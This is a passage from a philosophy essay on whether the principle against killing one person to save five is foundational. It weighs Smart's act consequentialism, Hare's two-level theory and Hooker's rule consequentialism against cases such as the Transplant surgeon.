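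The disagreement matters most in Transplant, because the surgeon in that example is, by stipulation, not mistaken. Yudkowsky considers replying that no human could be as certain as such examples require, but he admits this seems to him like a dodge. If the surgeon knows that the killing would have the best results, her fallibility gives her no reason to refuse.

Smart accepted that his view separates doing right from deserving praise. He thought that a man who jumped into a river in 1938 and saved Adolf Hitler without recognising him would have acted wrongly, but that people should praise the man because it is useful to encourage that kind of courage. Smart also imagined promising a dying friend on a desert island to give the friend's money to a jockey club. He thought he ought to break the promise secretly and give the money to a hospital, and that anyone who found out ought to condemn him.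 By this reasoning, the surgeon might be right to kill the patient even though everyone else might be right to condemn her. Smart's view is consistent, but it leaves blame with very little connection to whether the person did wrong.

### Hare's two levels

Hare thought that the conflict between rules and results comes from confusing two levels of moral thinking. At the critical level, we look at a situation impartially and in full detail and choose whatever is best overall for everyone affected. A being with unlimited knowledge and no human weaknesses, whom Hare calls the archangel, would think only at this level. At the intuitive level, we follow simple principles we learned as children or from experience. Hare borrows George Orwell's word "prole" for someone who could think only at this level. Each of us is partly like both, and we should use critical thinking to choose the principles we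 then follow intuitively.

The principle that would do the most good if people followed it perfectly is not always the best one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, a principle that permitted adultery when a marriage was already breaking up might be better in theory than one that simply forbade adultery, but could do more harm in practice because seducers are good at persuading themselves that a marriage is over. A principle that permits killing one person to save five has the same weakness.

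Hare used this account to answer people who object to consequentialism with unusual cases, such as a sheriff who could prevent great harm by hanging an innocent man and would never be found out. He compared the objection to an argument against seat belts. If wearing a seat belt reduces the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increases it in 5%, it makes sense to always wear one, however vividly someone describes a rare crash in which it does harm.

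He also insisted that moral principles are more than rules of thumb, because decent people feel bad about breaking them. Hare imagined smuggling a woman out of East Germany in his luggage and lying to the border guards. He would be sure that he ought to lie, but he would still feel guilty, and he thought he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt. He also expected any decent person to shrink from shooting a captive in Jim's position. Bernard Williams had used our qualms about this case against utilitarians. Hare replied that utilitarians have good reasons to raise people to have such qualms, so the qualms do not show that Jim should refuse.

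This weakens the argument from people's reactions to cases, as Greene's hypothesis about an automatic alarm does. But it gives no positive support to consequentialism, because decent people would also have these reactions if the principle were a basic truth.

Williams and J. L. Mackie doubted that anyone could think at both levels at once. The surgeon is supposed to find the killing unthinkable, and also to believe that her horror is only a device for producing good results. Williams argued that moral responses "constitute a way of seeing the situation", which cannot be combined with seeing it as the archangel does. Hare replied that a commander in battle can think about tactics, the aim of victory and the principles of war at the same time. The encyclopedia points out that this comparison fits rules of thumb, which a commander will drop as soon as they stop helping him win. A principle meant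 to resist temptation has to be harder to drop.

### Whether the reasons must stay secret

If Williams is right, the rule may work best for people who don't know its purpose. According to Smart, Henry Sidgwick similarly thought it quite probable that utilitarians should not spread their doctrine too widely, since most people would apply it badly. Smart wanted to spread it as widely as possible, because he thought hydrogen bombs were a greater danger than divorce and that utilitarianism encouraged good sense in international relations.

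People can keep the rule while knowing the real reasons for it. If it depended on deceiving them, that would be a serious objection. A man who has given up gambling may refuse even a small bet that he knows would do no harm, because he also knows what usually happens next. Understanding the reason for his rule helps him keep it. Someone who refuses to kill because she distrusts her own judgement can be just as open about her reasons. The difficulty returns only for people who have good evidence that they are better judges than most. A utilitarian who wanted them to keep the rule to preserve everyone else's trust might be tempted to hide that evidence from them or let them make exceptions in secret.

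### When the rules decide what is wrong

Rule consequentialists avoid this temptation by using rules to define which acts are wrong, not only to guide people's decisions. In one version the encyclopedia gives, an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of each new generation accepted it. Brad Hooker is the best-known living defender of this kind of theory. A later revision of the encyclopedia's *Rule Consequentialism* explains that many defenders also think a moral code must be suitable for everyone to know about. The surgeon then acts wrongly even if her calculation is perfect, because patients would be terrified of hospitals if the public code let surgeons do this.

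In 1965 David Lyons argued that a theory based on rules collapses into one that judges each act separately. If breaking a rule against killing patients would be best in some case, the rule "do not kill patients, except in cases like this" would have better results. The same is true of every other such case, so we have to keep adding exceptions until the rule requires exactly what an ordinary consequentialist would do. Hare happily accepted this about critical thinking, where principles can be as detailed as we like.

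Rule consequentialists reply that Lyons's argument works only if we compare the results of people *complying* with each rule. They instead compare the results of people *accepting* each rule, which include the burden of teaching it and its effects on trust. A more complicated code might do five units more good once people had accepted it, but if teaching it did six units more harm, the simpler code would be better. People would also feel less safe if they knew everyone was willing to add exceptions. This is a good reply, but it means the best code will sometimes forbid the act with the best results, which brings back the charge of rule worship.

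Critics add that it is incoherent to choose rules for their good results and then refuse to produce the best results. Hooker answers that a rule consequentialist need not aim to produce as much good as possible. She may want to act in ways that she can justify impartially, and believe that following the best code is how to do that. Rajczi, in *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism*, accepts that this defeats the most common forms of the objection. But it limits how much the theory can support the principle, because Hooker argues for rule consequentialism mainly on the ground that it explains moral rules we already find convincing. Someone who doubts that killing one person to save five is wrong can therefore doubt the theory for the same reason.

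Hooker's code also includes a rule requiring people to prevent disasters, even if they have to break other rules to do it. Janik would presumably have to kill the bystander to save millions of people. The rule does not bring back the collapse, because it applies only when very much more good is at stake. In effect, it sets a sliding threshold. Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, examines whether the rule is too vague.

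Rule consequentialists can at least say what would determine the threshold, which Michael Moore and other threshold deontologists find hard to do. They would set it at the point where teaching people to make exceptions starts to do more good than harm. That point would be very difficult to find, and the people applying the rule would still be fallible.

### What the victim can complain of

Suppose the surgeon kills the patient and is right that this will save the five. On the argument from error, her mistake was to trust a kind of judgement that usually fails. That seems a strange complaint for the patient to make, because he could make the same one if she had correctly guessed his blood type instead of testing it. He objects to being killed for other people's benefit, however reliable surgeons are in general.

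Rule consequentialists have a better answer than people who appeal only to the risk of error. They can say that the best code gives every patient a right not to be killed, and that violating a right wrongs the person who holds it, whatever the reason for having such rights. Rules about property may exist because they benefit society, but a thief still wrongs the person he steals from. This explains why the patient himself has a complaint. However, it makes his right depend on how much good the code does, which depends on what people are like. If everyone were an excellent judge and nobody minded the danger of being killed for their organs, the best code might allow surgeons to kill. Critics such as McNaughton and Rawling hold that some moral rules are not contingent in this way. Hare could reply that our intuitions suit ordinary life and are a poor guide to such a strange world. But the patient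 in that world would lose just as much as the one in ours, and it is hard to see why he would have a weaker complaint.

All these defences make the principle foundational at most in the sense that people should check it before they count benefits. The argument from error supports this order without relying on Anscombe's comparison with framework rules, because someone who starts counting the lives she could save may talk herself into a killing that saves nobody. But the principle's authority comes from the good that people do by following it, and it is only one of several useful rules.

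People who think the principle is a basic truth can use the argument from error as a further reason not to make exceptions. In practice they may behave exactly like Hare's well-brought-up consequentialist. But they disagree with Hare about a surgeon who refuses to kill when killing really would have had the best results. Hare would say that her refusal was rational, because it was the sort of choice most likely to be right, but that it was not in fact right. Someone who thinks the principle is a basic truth would say that she had nothing to regret except that she could not save the five.
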